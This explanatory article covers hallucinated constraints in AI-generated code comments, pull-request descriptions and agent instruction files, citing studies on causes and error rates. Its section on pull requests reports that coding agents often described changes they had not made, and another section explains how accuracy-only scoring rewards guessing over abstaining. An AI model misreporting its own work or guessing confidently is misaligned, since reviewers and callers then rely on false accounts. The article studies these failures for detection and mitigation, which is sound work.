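# Hallucinated constraints in generated technical text: how false requirements arise, what harm they do and how they are detected

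## What is a hallucinated constraint?

In technical text about software, a constraint is any statement about what must be true, what users may do or what the software guarantees. Examples are "the list must not be empty" and "the server keeps deleted files for 30 days". Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by predicting how it is likely to continue. They now write many of the comments, manuals and operating instructions that programmers rely on. A hallucinated constraint is one that a language model states although neither the software nor any authoritative source supports it.

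A function (in Java, a method) is a named piece of code that takes inputs, called parameters, and returns a result. The code that uses it is the caller. A function that cannot produce a sensible result may throw an exception, an error signal that interrupts the normal flow. The caller can catch the exception and handle the problem; if no caller does, the program usually stops. Programmers document a function in a docstring, a structured comment beside the code, called Javadoc in Java. It has sections for the parameters, the return value and the exceptions, so that other programmers can call the function without reading its code.

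### The Gamma function and the missing exception

Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, had language models write comments for Java methods without seeing the original comments, and checked 540 of the results by hand. One method takes a number `a`, the shape parameter of the Gamma distribution, a family of probability curves defined only for positive `a`. GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, wrote that the method throws a `MathException` if `a` is not positive, but the code returns `Double.NaN` instead. NaN, short for "not a number", is a special value for results that have no numerical meaning, and a program that receives it keeps running.

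In the false sentence, the model attached a real exception to a condition that does not trigger it. The code matches the regularized gamma routines of Apache Commons Math, an open-source Java library. The ordinary documentation of that class, which Adobe's *Class Gamma* reproduces, lists a `MathException` only for cases where the algorithm fails to converge. In the source code of a later version, Apache Commons still returns NaN for `a` ≤ 0, and a test that Apache Commons wrote for the successor routine uses NaN, 0 and −1 as inputs under the comment "No exception thrown. The result is NaN."

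Now take a programmer who trusts the comment. The routine computes the probability that a Gamma-distributed quantity is at most `x`, and the program is to raise an alarm when a measurement is improbably high:

```java
double p;
try {
    p = Gamma.regularizedGammaP(a, x);
} catch (MathException e) {
    reportBadInput(a);
    return;
}
if (p > 0.99) {
    raiseAlarm();
}
```

The programmer anticipated bad input and wrote a branch for it. But when `a` = −1, the branch never runs, `p` becomes NaN, and the test `p > 0.99` is false, so no alarm goes off. *NUM07-J. Do not attempt comparisons with NaN*, a rule in CERT's widely used secure-coding standard, explains that every comparison with NaN is false except "not equal", which is always true. Even the obvious check, `p == Double.NaN`, therefore fails. `Double.isNaN` works, but someone who expects an exception has no reason to call it.

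The value then spreads to later calculations. A companion rule, CERT's *NUM08-J. Check floating-point inputs for exceptional values*, gives the example of a bank balance. The program reads a deposit of NaN and checks whether it would push the balance past the largest representable number. The comparison is false, so the program accepts the deposit and adds it. The program doesn't crash, but the balance is now NaN, and so is every value calculated from it. CERT's NaN comes from user input, but the arithmetic is the same in the Gamma case, where the first visible symptom may appear several functions away from the comment that caused it. The harm in the Gamma case is hypothetical, because the comment comes from an experiment and the alarm program is an illustration.

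### Preconditions, guarantees and the rule for safe documents

In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, set out to prove properties of programs from axioms, much as geometers prove theorems. Two notions from that tradition do most of the work here. A precondition is what must be true before someone uses a function. A guarantee, or postcondition, is what the function assures once it has run, provided that the precondition held at the start. Together they form the function's contract, a term that Bertrand Meyer brought into software development. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, give a compact example, a function `findMax` that finds the largest number in a list `a`:

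- Precondition: |a| > 0, meaning that the list has at least one element.
- Guarantee: result ∈ a, and result ≥ x for every x in a.

Limits and exceptions fit into the same scheme. A limit is a constraint on a size, number, rate or duration, and it can be a precondition ("send no more than 10 MB") or a guarantee ("replies within two seconds"). A sentence of the form "throws E if C" is a guarantee, even though it looks like a restriction on the input, because it specifies what will happen when C is true.

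Suppose the code has precondition P and guarantee Q, while the document gives them as P′ and Q′. A caller's author who knows only the document is safe if both of these implications hold:

- P′ ⇒ P. Anyone who meets the documented precondition also meets the real one.
- (P′ and Q) ⇒ Q′. On every such call, what the code really delivers includes everything in the documented guarantee.

P′ appears in the formula for guarantees because a document guarantees nothing about calls that break its own precondition. *Behavioral subtyping through typed assertions* (Toth, 2011) gives the same pair of formulas for a related problem, in which a subclass, a specialised version of some code, replaces the class that the caller was written to use. The replacement must "require no more and promise no less". In documentation, the real code takes the place of the documented code. A theorem in Meyer's *Theory of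 Programs* (2015) is even closer to a documentation writer's situation. If a correct implementation is kept and only its specification changes, the program stays correct if the new precondition is at least as strong as the old one and the new guarantee is at most as strong as the old one. One condition is at least as strong as another if the first implies the second.

For `findMax`, the possible mistakes work out as follows.

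| Mistake in the document | Example | Effect on a caller who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented precondition | "The list must be sorted" | Sorts the list for nothing; the result is still right |
| Omitted precondition | No word about empty lists | May pass an empty list, for which the code assures nothing |
| Invented guarantee | "The result is never negative" | Uses the result as a position in a table and fails on a list of negative numbers |
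| Omitted guarantee | Only "returns an element of the list" | Relies on less than the code delivers; safe |

So an invented precondition usually just wastes effort, while an invented guarantee leads callers to rely on behavior the function doesn't provide. But an invented precondition can do more harm than that. If the caller sorts the list in place to satisfy it, other code that depended on the original order may break. Someone may also conclude that the function is useless for unsorted data and write a worse one.

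The guarantee in the Gamma comment is wrong. The code accepts any `a`, and so does the comment when read as a description of behaviour, so P′ implies P. But for `a` ≤ 0 the code returns NaN, while a caller who relies on the comment expects an exception. The caller can't fix this mismatch except by ignoring the comment.

### One sentence, two readings

Much real documentation leaves it unclear whether the caller must meet a constraint or the function enforces it. A generated docstring for a function `sendBatch` might include "at most 1,000 items" when the code has no limit.

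One programmer reads the phrase as a precondition and sends 5,000 items in five calls where one would have worked, which is a small loss. A second programmer reads it to mean that `sendBatch` rejects lists of more than 1,000 items, and so passes along whatever list a user uploads without counting. The code doesn't reject long lists, so a list of five million items goes through. In the notation above, the second programmer has moved the limit from P′ to Q′ by assuming that any list is allowed and that the function will reject those with more than 1,000 items.

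Under the classical theory, the second reading is a mistake. Eiffel Software, the company behind the language Meyer designed around contracts, teaches that a function's body should never test its own precondition, because meeting it is the caller's responsibility. Java programmers often have the function check its inputs and throw an exception instead, so the mistake is somewhat understandable in a reader used to Java.

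The wording of a precondition seldom makes clear what happens when it is violated. In the documentation of another numerical library, oremif's *regularizedGammaP*, the shape parameter "Must be positive", and the only exception listed is for a calculation that does not converge. A reader cannot tell from this whether −1 produces an error, a NaN or a meaningless number. Apache's test for invalid arguments carries the heading that `a` "cannot be NaN, negative or zero", but the line of code beneath it passes exactly those values and expects a result. Human authors wrote such ambiguous sentences long before language models did. A hallucinated precondition, however, has no true reading, and it is harmless only as long as every reader treats it as a duty on the caller.

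### Neighbouring kinds of error

Hallucination is a broad term for fluent output that is factually wrong or has no basis in the source material. Like earlier surveys, *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026) divides it into intrinsic hallucination, which conflicts with the source, and extrinsic hallucination, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. The Gamma comment is intrinsic because it conflicts with the line that returns NaN, which was in the text the model received. An extrinsic example would be a model that sees only the code that contacts a web service and writes that the service accepts 100 requests a minute. That claim might be true, and it counts as a hallucinated constraint only if the service's configuration, documentation and operators do not support it either.

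Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, define hallucination in generated code more narrowly. They count only explicit conflicts with the requirements, the surrounding code or real-world knowledge, and exclude errors of reasoning. By their definition, a program that sets a term of a sequence to 1 where the task gives 3 contains a hallucination, while a program that reads a list entry before it exists has a bug. They acknowledge that the output alone often does not show which process went wrong. The distinction matters little for documentation, where the only test is whether a constraint lacks support, because a false comment misleads the caller equally whether it came from losing a line of the context or from faulty reasoning about it.

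A stale statement was true when someone wrote it and became false after a later change, whereas a hallucinated one was never true of any version of the software. For the Gamma routine, "Throws `MathException` if the algorithm fails to converge" was correct for the older class. The later version throws a `MaxCountExceededException` instead, so anyone who kept the old sentence in an internal manual now has a false constraint.

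People also write constraints that were never true. In *NUMBERS-40*, a clean-up of a sister library in Apache Commons, a contributor deleted a line from two docstrings about an exception thrown when the result is too large for a `long`, an integer type. Both methods return a `double`, a floating-point number, so the line was probably left over from a similar method. The same change added many exceptions that the docstrings had omitted. The term "code-comment inconsistency" covers all such mismatches between comment and code, whoever wrote the comment and whenever it became wrong.

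An omitted constraint is real but missing from the text. *Relaxing Behavioural Inheritance* (2013) gives the example of a car brake that is specified to work in any circumstance but works only below 160 km/h. A driver who relies on the specification would not know about the limit. One generated comment that Kang and colleagues examined allowed any compression method on a predefined list, although the developer's own comment restricted the choice to four. Nothing in the code of the method or its class revealed this restriction. A constraint can thus come from what the developer meant to support rather than from the code, and a model given only the code has no access to it.

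Hallucinated constraints also differ from invented names. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) defines library hallucinations as references to libraries, functions or parameters that do not exist, along with wrong data types. In code, these tend to cause an error when the program loads or reaches the line. In a comment, they send the reader looking for something that isn't there, as when a model in the study by Kang and colleagues referred to an `addOption` method that the relevant classes lacked. A false constraint about a real function causes no such error. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of prompts that ask models for things that cannot be done, nearly half of the hallucinated answers would fail at installation, import or compilation, but 43% would compile and run, leaving a false claim as the only sign of the hallucination.

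A documented constraint may also describe planned behavior that the code does not yet implement. For example, a team may agree that `sendBatch` will reject more than 1,000 items and write this into the docstring a month before anyone writes the check. This constraint is not a hallucination, because it has an authoritative source. Until the check is added, however, it is just as dangerous as a hallucinated constraint to a caller who relies on the rejection, and someone who compares only the docstring with the code cannot tell which kind it is.

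All of these errors can occur in docstrings and reference manuals. Generated constraints also appear in pull-request descriptions (the notes that accompany a proposed code change), runbooks (the step-by-step instructions that operators follow when a system fails) and, more recently, instruction files for coding agents, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. It reads the instruction file at the start of each session, so it can follow a constraint that another model invented. Internal documentation may be especially prone to fabrication. In *Refusing the Impossible*, prompts that presented the impossible task as internal documentation led to fabricated answers 64% of the time, 21 percentage points more than prompts that presented it as a question.

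## Why do language models write requirements that the code does not have?

If models fabricate more when a task looks like internal documentation, the form of a text probably matters as well as what the model knows. Docstrings have a place for exceptions and limits, and models tend to fill it. Other causes lie in what the model can see, how well it reads, how developers train and score it, and whether the code is correct. A false sentence can have several of these causes, and readers can rarely identify them from the sentence alone.

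### Empty slots

In Javadoc, the tag `@throws` introduces the name of an exception and the condition that triggers it. Human authors use stock phrases for this. *What Should Developers Be Aware Of?* (2012), a study of software library documentation, gives the typical example of an `IllegalArgumentException` thrown "if groupID is null". Training data contains a great many such lines. Once a model has written the tag, the most likely continuation is an exception that similar functions throw, whether or not the function being documented throws it.

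The closest experimental evidence for this explanation comes from a different kind of form. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) asked thirteen models the same question about the same input and changed only the answer format. One input was a social-media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of the replies, so their mood could not be known. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 invented a public reaction in 1 of 40 trials when it answered in prose, and in all 40 when it had to fill in a required mood field in JSON, a structured data format. It never invented a reaction when the form also accepted "insufficient evidence".

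Applying this to docstrings is an inference, because Usman's forms had nothing to do with code. A docstring also restricts the writer less than a JSON form does, which probably matters, since the writer can hedge or leave out the `@throws` line. In a second test, on support calls without a transcript, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials when it had to pick from a fixed list, but it never invented a quotation in the free-text field, where it could write that no quote was available. Most of a docstring is free text, but the word after `@throws` has to be the name of an exception, which makes it more like the fixed list. The form is not the whole explanation, because several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, invented reactions in more than 90% of trials even in prose.

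Some evidence also suggests that models predict exceptions from surface patterns. In *Documentation vs. Code Patterns*, Hossain, Dwyer and Tasnim (2026) studied three systems that predict whether a test of a Java method should expect an exception. When they deleted every `@throws` line from the documentation in the input, accuracy fell by at most 0.16 percentage points. In one system, replacing three or four influential pieces of text often reversed a correct prediction, and many of these pieces were just line breaks. The models were small by current standards, and they predicted tests rather than writing comments. Accuracy was also measured only on tests that need an exception, so it would not show whether a system predicts too many. Still, two systems scored above 90% on every set of tests while hardly using the documented conditions.

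Some software is designed to fill in missing values. *Automated Hardware Validation Test Plan Generation for Large Scale AI Datacenter Platforms* (2026) describes a system in which a language model completes blank fields in a hardware specification, using the component type, the failure description and any other fields that have values. The system never overwrites the original data, but a later reader may mistake the generated values for requirements unless someone labels or checks them.

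### Code and intentions outside the prompt

In the experiment that produced the Gamma comment, Kang and colleagues gave the models only a method. They sorted one model's errors into four types, three of which involve something missing from the prompt.

One type of hallucination is called "lacking code context". In one example, a method returned a `Node` object, and the model wrote that the object includes start and end locations in the source code. The `Node` class has no such fields, but nothing in the prompt ruled them out, and many program analysis tools record locations. To describe the object correctly, the model would have needed the whole `Node` class and perhaps the code of other classes that the method calls.

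Exceptions cause the same difficulty because they can pass from one method to another. *Revisiting Exception Handling Practices with Exception Flow Analysis* (2017) gives an example in which method A calls B, and B calls C and the library method `getPath`. C can throw an `IOException` and `getPath` an `InvalidPathException`, and both can reach A. The first line of a Java method may list the exceptions it can throw, but here the `InvalidPathException` is missing from the list. Anyone documenting A therefore has to read C's code and the documentation of `getPath`. A model that sees only A can leave the exceptions out or guess.

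Reading more code would not have prevented the type of error that Kang and colleagues call "hallucinating intent". Their example is the compression comment, which allowed a whole list of methods when the developer supported only four. Under the rule for safe documents, the model's precondition is too weak, so a caller can satisfy it and still pass an unsupported method.

The remaining type of missing information is the "hallucinated reference". In one example, the model wrote that `getOptions` returns a list of all options added with `addOption`, a method that does not exist. Java programmers often write "add" and "get" methods in pairs, so the name was a reasonable guess. But callers cannot use or check the guarantee, as written, about what the list contains.

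All three problems are likely to be worse inside companies. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 60 papers and concluded that hallucinations are more likely with private code and proprietary interfaces, because too little of either appears in training data. When a prompt omits how a popular library behaves, a model can often fill the gap from its training, but it can't do this for a company's billing service.

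### Misreading code in plain view

The Gamma comment belongs to the fourth type, "code mischaracterization", because the prompt contained the deciding line. The model interpreted part of the method correctly, identifying `a` as the shape parameter. Kang and colleagues found that this type and missing code context were the two most common types.

Their categories describe what is wrong with a comment and what a reader would need in order to notice it, but not what went wrong inside the model. In the Gamma comment, the model may have misread the code, or it may have filled the `@throws` slot with the usual consequence of a bad argument and ignored the line that contradicted it. The comment is consistent with both explanations, which point to different remedies (a model that reads code better or a different template).

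Earlier models had difficulty predicting which exception a program would raise. In *ThrowBench* (2025), a benchmark for this task, average scores on Java programs ranged from 21 to 35 out of 100. Models have become much better at programming since then, so these scores help explain old errors more than current ones.

### A guess scores better than a blank

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation of why a model guesses when it could leave the exception out or write "unknown". The argument has two parts, one about how models first learn and one about how developers score them afterwards.

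During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Kalai and colleagues assume, generously, that this collection contains no errors. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the sizes of the two sets. Then they turn the model into a classifier, which accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Finally they imagine a test of this classifier in which half the examples are valid texts and half are errors drawn at random. They prove that

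error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The term δ measures miscalibration, here the difference between the model and real text in the total probability of texts above the threshold. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small. The factor 2 comes from how the test weights its examples. Errors together make up half of the test, so each one has a weight of 1/(2|E|). The classifier accepts an error only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that weight. A similar calculation covers valid texts that the classifier rejects.

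A calibrated model will make errors wherever no pattern separates true statements from false ones. Birthdays are the standard example, with 364 wrong dates for every right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model just after pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The request limit of an internal web service is similar, because somebody chose the number and public text may never mention it.

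Later training could teach the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Suppose a model is 40% sure that a limit is 100 requests a minute. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.4 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in their survey gave no credit for abstaining. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which runs tests on models' repairs to real software. The tests don't check docstrings, so a false one in a repair wouldn't lower the score.

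They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. For a confidence threshold t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right exceeds t. If t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, and the guess with a 40% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points. Abstaining is better because it scores 0.

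*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, added an experiment with four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained when it judged the two answers inconsistent. This safeguard reduced errors but also lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so ranking models by accuracy would penalize the safeguard. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, stated in the prompt, the safeguard raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55.

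The argument fits an invented request limit better than it fits the Gamma comment, because that comment was about a public library and the prompt contained the correct answer. Kalai and colleagues face a similar difficulty with references to books and articles, which models are notorious for inventing even though real references usually appear many times in training text. They suggest that the model may be a poor way of storing such facts, which is a different cause from rarity.

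Other researchers emphasise different causes. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites both the statistical argument and a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program could look up a fixed list of facts, abstain on everything else and never hallucinate. Training on human ratings is another possible cause. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so a model can earn more reward for a plausible invention than for admitting ignorance. These explanations are compatible. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations.

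Telling a model to abstain works to some extent. In a small test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction alone stopped GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from inventing answers, but the model then also declined 10% of the answerable questions. A rigid form can cancel the benefit. When Usman told models not to infer a mood without evidence, fabrication in an early version of the prose task dropped from 39% to 4%. When models had to fill in required fields, the same instruction made no difference for four of six models.

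### When the code itself is wrong

When code has a bug, a docstring that describes the code accurately can still mislead, because it presents the bug as a rule. The next programmer may then preserve the bug on purpose. Such a docstring is not strictly a hallucinated constraint, since the code does behave as described.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, tried to generate better tests for 318 faulty Java methods from Defects4J, a public collection of real bugs and their repairs. One method, `StringUtils.equals`, should treat "abc" as equal to the same letters stored in a different kind of text object, but the faulty version returned false. They had a model write a docstring from each method's faulty code, then write tests from the docstring without seeing the code. This works only if the docstring describes what the developer intended.

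They compared two prompts. The simple one asked for the method's function and intention, and warned that the code might be buggy. The advanced one told the model to look first for errors of logic and for missing safeguards, such as checks for empty or extreme inputs, and then to describe a correct and robust version. Zhao and colleagues inspected the docstrings that two models wrote with the advanced prompt:

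| Docstrings from faulty code | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved the bug | 48 (15%) | 66 (21%) |
| Described the corrected behavior | 198 (62%) | 151 (47%) |
| Neither | 72 (23%) | 101 (32%) |

Even a prompt designed to catch bugs left many of them in the documentation. Zhao and colleagues did not inspect docstrings from the simple prompt, so we can see the better prompt's effect only in the tests. With that prompt, the average number of methods across all the models with at least one test that confirmed the bug fell from about 48 to 42, and the number with a test that exposed it rose from 73 to 87. The quality of the docstring clearly mattered, since half of Gemini's 48 bug-preserving docstrings led to a test that confirmed the bug, compared with 19 of the other 270.

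Correcting the description but not the code creates the opposite danger. One of the methods puts tooltip text into HTML, the language of web pages. The repaired version first escapes the text, replacing characters that a browser could take for code, while the faulty version inserts it unchanged. With the simple prompt, the model wrote that the text "should be properly escaped", which turned the bug into a requirement on the caller. With the advanced prompt, it wrote that the method ensures proper escaping and returns an empty title if the text is `null`, Java's marker for a missing value.

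That is useful for writing tests, but beside the unrepaired method it would promise behavior the code does not have. A programmer who relied on it could pass a stranger's text straight into a web page. The sentence about `null` would also be false, because Java inserts the word "null" when it joins a missing value to text. The advanced prompt also raised the share of tests that expected wholly invented behavior, found in neither the faulty nor the repaired code, from 16% to 18%.

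### What more context and stronger models can remove

More context helps most when the missing fact is written down somewhere. A coding agent can open the `Node` class or look up `getPath`, which the models in the 2024 experiment could not do. Kang and colleagues doubt that more context fully solves the problem, because a model that misreads one method may also misread the additional code. Stronger models should misread code less often.

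A developer's intention is harder to supply to a model. Context can help if a design document or configuration file records the intention. Otherwise, a stronger model can only make better guesses. Gemini's 62% shows that these guesses can be quite good, but the bugs in Defects4J come from open-source projects, and the models may have been trained on the repaired code. Zhao and colleagues warn that in proprietary or highly specialised systems, a model may lack the knowledge to infer what the developer wanted and may invent an intention instead.

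A model that writes better tests from correct code can do worse when the code is faulty. When models wrote tests directly from code, those with the highest share of bug-exposing tests from repaired code also tended to have the highest share of bug-confirming tests from faulty code (a correlation of 0.72), presumably because a model that follows code closely also reproduces its mistakes. Extra context did not solve this. Models wrote an average of 187 bug-exposing tests from the simple docstring alone, but only 122 when the prompt also included the faulty code.

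Whether a model fills empty slots depends more on its training than on its size. In Usman's experiment with the post, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of three Anthropic models, refused in all 40 trials to complete the required form. The mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 invented an answer in 90% of trials, and the largest, Opus 4.8, in 13%. GPT-5.5 stopped inventing answers when it was allowed to leave a field open, but the nine models with downloadable weights still invented them in 60% to 100% of trials. The equivalent for a docstring would be an instruction to omit any exception or limit that the model cannot trace to a line of code or a written source. Usman's results suggest that some models would follow this instruction and others would fill the slot anyway.

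## How often is generated technical text wrong about constraints?

Published error rates for generated technical text range from about 2% to about 50%. Some models are better than others, but a large part of the difference comes from the unit of counting. Counting a whole comment as inaccurate because of one false sentence gives a much higher rate than counting each sentence separately. Most researchers also counted false constraints together with all other mistakes.

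### Comments on Java methods

The oldest of these rates comes from the experiment that produced the Gamma comment. Kang and colleagues had three models each comment on 180 public methods from the Java projects in Defects4J, for a total of 540 comments. One author compared every comment with the developer's own comment, the method's code and the code of the methods it called. A comment counted as inaccurate if any statement in it was false. At least half of the comments from StarCoder, an openly available code model, were inaccurate, as were a third of those from GPT-3.5 (GPT-3 in the paper) and a fifth of those from GPT-4.

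All three models are long out of date, and the sample was hard. Kang and colleagues chose the methods with the longest developer comments, from files in which developers had fixed a bug. Such methods probably need more explanation, and a longer comment has more room for errors. The labelling also involved judgement. A second author independently labelled a subset, and 87% of the first author's labels for it matched those the two agreed on after discussion. Kang and colleagues could label only 141 of the 180 GPT-3.5 comments without ambiguity.

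Kang and colleagues did not count false constraints separately, but all four examples they print are constraints: a set of compression methods that a caller may choose from, the exception in the Gamma comment, and two guarantees about what a method returns. Four hand-picked examples can't give a rate. Constraints are probably not a small share of the errors in Javadoc, however, since so much of Javadoc is about parameters, return values and exceptions.

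Developers' own comments contain errors too. For *On the Quality of AI-Generated Source Code Comments*, Guelman, Leal and colleagues (2026) drew 142 classes and 273 methods from popular Java projects such as Spring Boot and Guava. They used only files newer than the models' training data, so that no model could have memorised the original comments. Two of them read the originals and replaced any that either reader considered inaccurate, which came to 6%. The projects and the standard of accuracy differ from those of Kang and colleagues, so this 6% is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 20%, but a fair assessment of a model would compare its error rate with that of developers rather than with zero.

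The same two readers then graded the comments that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote for the 415 classes and methods:

| Grade | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Equivalent to the original, or better | 58.8% |
| Needs minor changes | 21.4% |
| Needs significant changes | 17.1% |
| Entirely wrong | 2.7% |

The 2.7% is compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding that a third of GPT-3.5 comments were inaccurate, because the grades measure how far a comment is from the original. The lowest grade is for comments that are useless as a replacement. One such comment, for a method that always throws an exception, included the exception but also a false claim that the method replaces all the values in a map. A comment with one invented exception among nine correct lines could easily have received a better grade.

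Omissions also lowered the grade. One method sets a quiet period before a program shuts down. In their comment, the developers guaranteed that the program would accept any task submitted during this period and then restart the period, and they gave the default length as two seconds. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote only that the method sets the duration. The readers decided that the generated comment needed significant changes because it left out the guarantee and the default, although nothing in it was false.

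The readers also judged 27.7% of all the comments better than the originals. Their example for this top grade adds a requirement about which interfaces an object must implement in older versions of the platform. They checked the code to confirm that such comments were improvements, so this requirement is presumably real. An added requirement is a hallucinated constraint only if nothing supports it, and the grades don't show how often the model added a false one.

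### Descriptions of code changes

A coding agent usually submits its work as a pull request, with a description that explains the change to human reviewers. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for mismatches between the descriptions and the changes in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. They could not read them all, so they gave each one a similarity score:

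s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type.

The scope term compares the length of the description with the size of the change. The file-type term is low if, for instance, the description mentions tests but the agent edited no test files. The last term compares the wording with the type of task, such as a bug fix or a new feature. Gong and colleagues flagged the 406 pull requests (1.7%) that scored below 0.61 as strong mismatches.

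Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand to check the score. About 74% of the flagged ones were real mismatches, and the score flagged 55% of all the real mismatches. If both figures held for the whole collection, the true rate would be roughly 1.7% × 0.74 / 0.55, or 2.3%. They may not hold, because Gong and colleagues chose the 600 to cover all agents, task types and score ranges rather than drawing a simple random sample. They also counted partly accurate descriptions as accurate at this stage.

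The bigger problem for constraints is that the score can't detect most false ones. Suppose an agent adds a length check to `sendBatch` and writes that the function now rejects lists of more than 1,000 items, but the new code only logs a warning. The description has a sensible length, refers to the right kind of file and fits the task, so it gets a high score. The 1.7% is therefore weak evidence about false constraints.

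Gong and colleagues then classified by hand 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly mismatched. In 45.4% of these, the agent described changes it had not made. In 22.0% it left out significant changes, and 18.8% were generic or unfinished. Claiming a change that was not made can amount to a false guarantee, for example if the agent writes that it has added input validation.

Some descriptions of missing changes may have been plans for work that the agent never delivered. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the change is not empty and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". GitHub Copilot had the highest rate of flagged pull requests (8.7%, against 0.4% for Devin, another agent), and 74% of its mismatches were descriptions of missing changes. Maintainers merged only 8 of Copilot's 234 flagged pull requests. Across all five agents, they merged 28% of the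 flagged pull requests and 80% of the others. Without Copilot, the same counts give 62% and 82%, a much smaller gap.

People's descriptions of code changes are not obviously better than agents'. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people and found that the agents' descriptions resembled the code changes slightly more. On one measure, the average similarity was 0.83 for agents and 0.78 for people. This measure uses a small language model to turn the description and the code into lists of numbers, which are close together when the texts have related content. "Throws an exception if `a` is negative" and "returns NaN if `a` is negative" would probably get almost the same score. Agents' descriptions are therefore about as on topic as people's, but the comparison doesn't show whose are more often true.

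In *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025), human readers labelled 1,596 generated texts, which were either commit messages (short notes that record a code change) or review comments (notes that point out problems in a change). Depending on the model, 14.2% to 21.6% of the commit messages and 42.8% to 47.0% of the review comments contained a hallucination.

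The definition was broad enough to include review comments that described the change when they should have found a fault in it. Texts that conflicted with the code made up 13.1% to 19.8% of commit messages and 23.9% to 26.5% of review comments. One of these texts contained a false version limit. A developer had added support for protocol versions below 3 to the program Nomad, with the condition `ProtocolVersion < 3`, but the model wrote that the change fixed recovery "for protocol version 3". Anyone who runs version 3 would expect a fix that does not apply to them.

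Even these rates may be too low for constraints, because the readers had a separate category for texts they could not judge. For the two larger models, more than 40% of the review comments and about 16% of the commit messages fell into this category. Some of these texts were about things outside the visible snippet, such as whether `False` is the default value of a setting. An invented request limit would probably end up in this category too, since a reader can't confirm or refute it from a few changed lines. However, the largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues left out commercial models because of the cost. Today's leading models would very likely do better.

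### Paths and rules in instruction files

Errors can be counted more exactly in instruction files for coding agents, because many of the statements in them give the locations of files and folders. If an instruction file says the request handlers are in `src/server/routes/`, a reader can check whether that folder exists. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) extracted 41,090 such path claims from the instruction files of more than 3,200 open-source projects and could not find 2,182 of the paths (5.3%) in the projects.

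Many of the missing paths were examples, placeholders or references to files that the software generates, rather than errors. Ghimire and Damian reviewed a random sample of 180 missing paths and found that 76, or 42%, were real errors. The estimated rate of real errors is therefore 5.3% × 0.42, or 2.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9% to 2.6%. The same method gave 3.5% for README files, the introductions that projects write for human readers.

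They also went through the history of each project to separate stale claims from those that had never been true:

| | Path never existed while the claim was in the file | Path existed at first and disappeared later |
|---|---|---|
| Missing paths | 1,737 | 445 |
| Share of real errors in the sample | 31% | 94% |
| Estimated real errors | about 538 | about 417 |

About 56% of the real errors were thus wrong from the start. This is not a hallucination rate either, because these errors include files that were renamed before anyone wrote the claim and folders from a planned layout that nobody built, as well as files that seem invented. It is also unclear which claims a model wrote, since only a quarter of the instruction files had a visible trace of a coding agent in the commit that first added them. The share of missing paths was similar in files with such a trace (4.9%) and without one (5.5%).

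Claims about file paths are among the easiest technical claims to verify. An agent can list a project's files before it writes, and a reader can check a path in seconds. Checking whether a function rejects empty lists is harder, because the writer has to follow every branch of the code and perhaps read several other functions. False statements about behavior are therefore probably more common than false paths.

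The same instruction files contain dependency rules, which restrict what one part of a program may import from another part or from an outside library. These rules are constraints in the full sense, and they fared much worse. Of the 184 rules that Ghimire and Damian could check, existing code broke 33 (18%) on the day they were written. The true number is probably higher, because their checker missed a violation in 5 of 40 rules that it had passed.

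This does not mean that 18% of these constraints were hallucinated. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file, and several rules came from a migration that was still under way. One project's file had a rule against importing the library MUI, with the note "we are actively removing it", while 132 imports of MUI remained in the code. That rule is valid as an instruction for new code. It is false only if a reader takes it as a description of the existing code and assumes, for example, that the library is safe to delete. People also seem to have written most of these rules, since 24 of the 33 came from commits with no trace of an agent.

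### From one claim to a whole document

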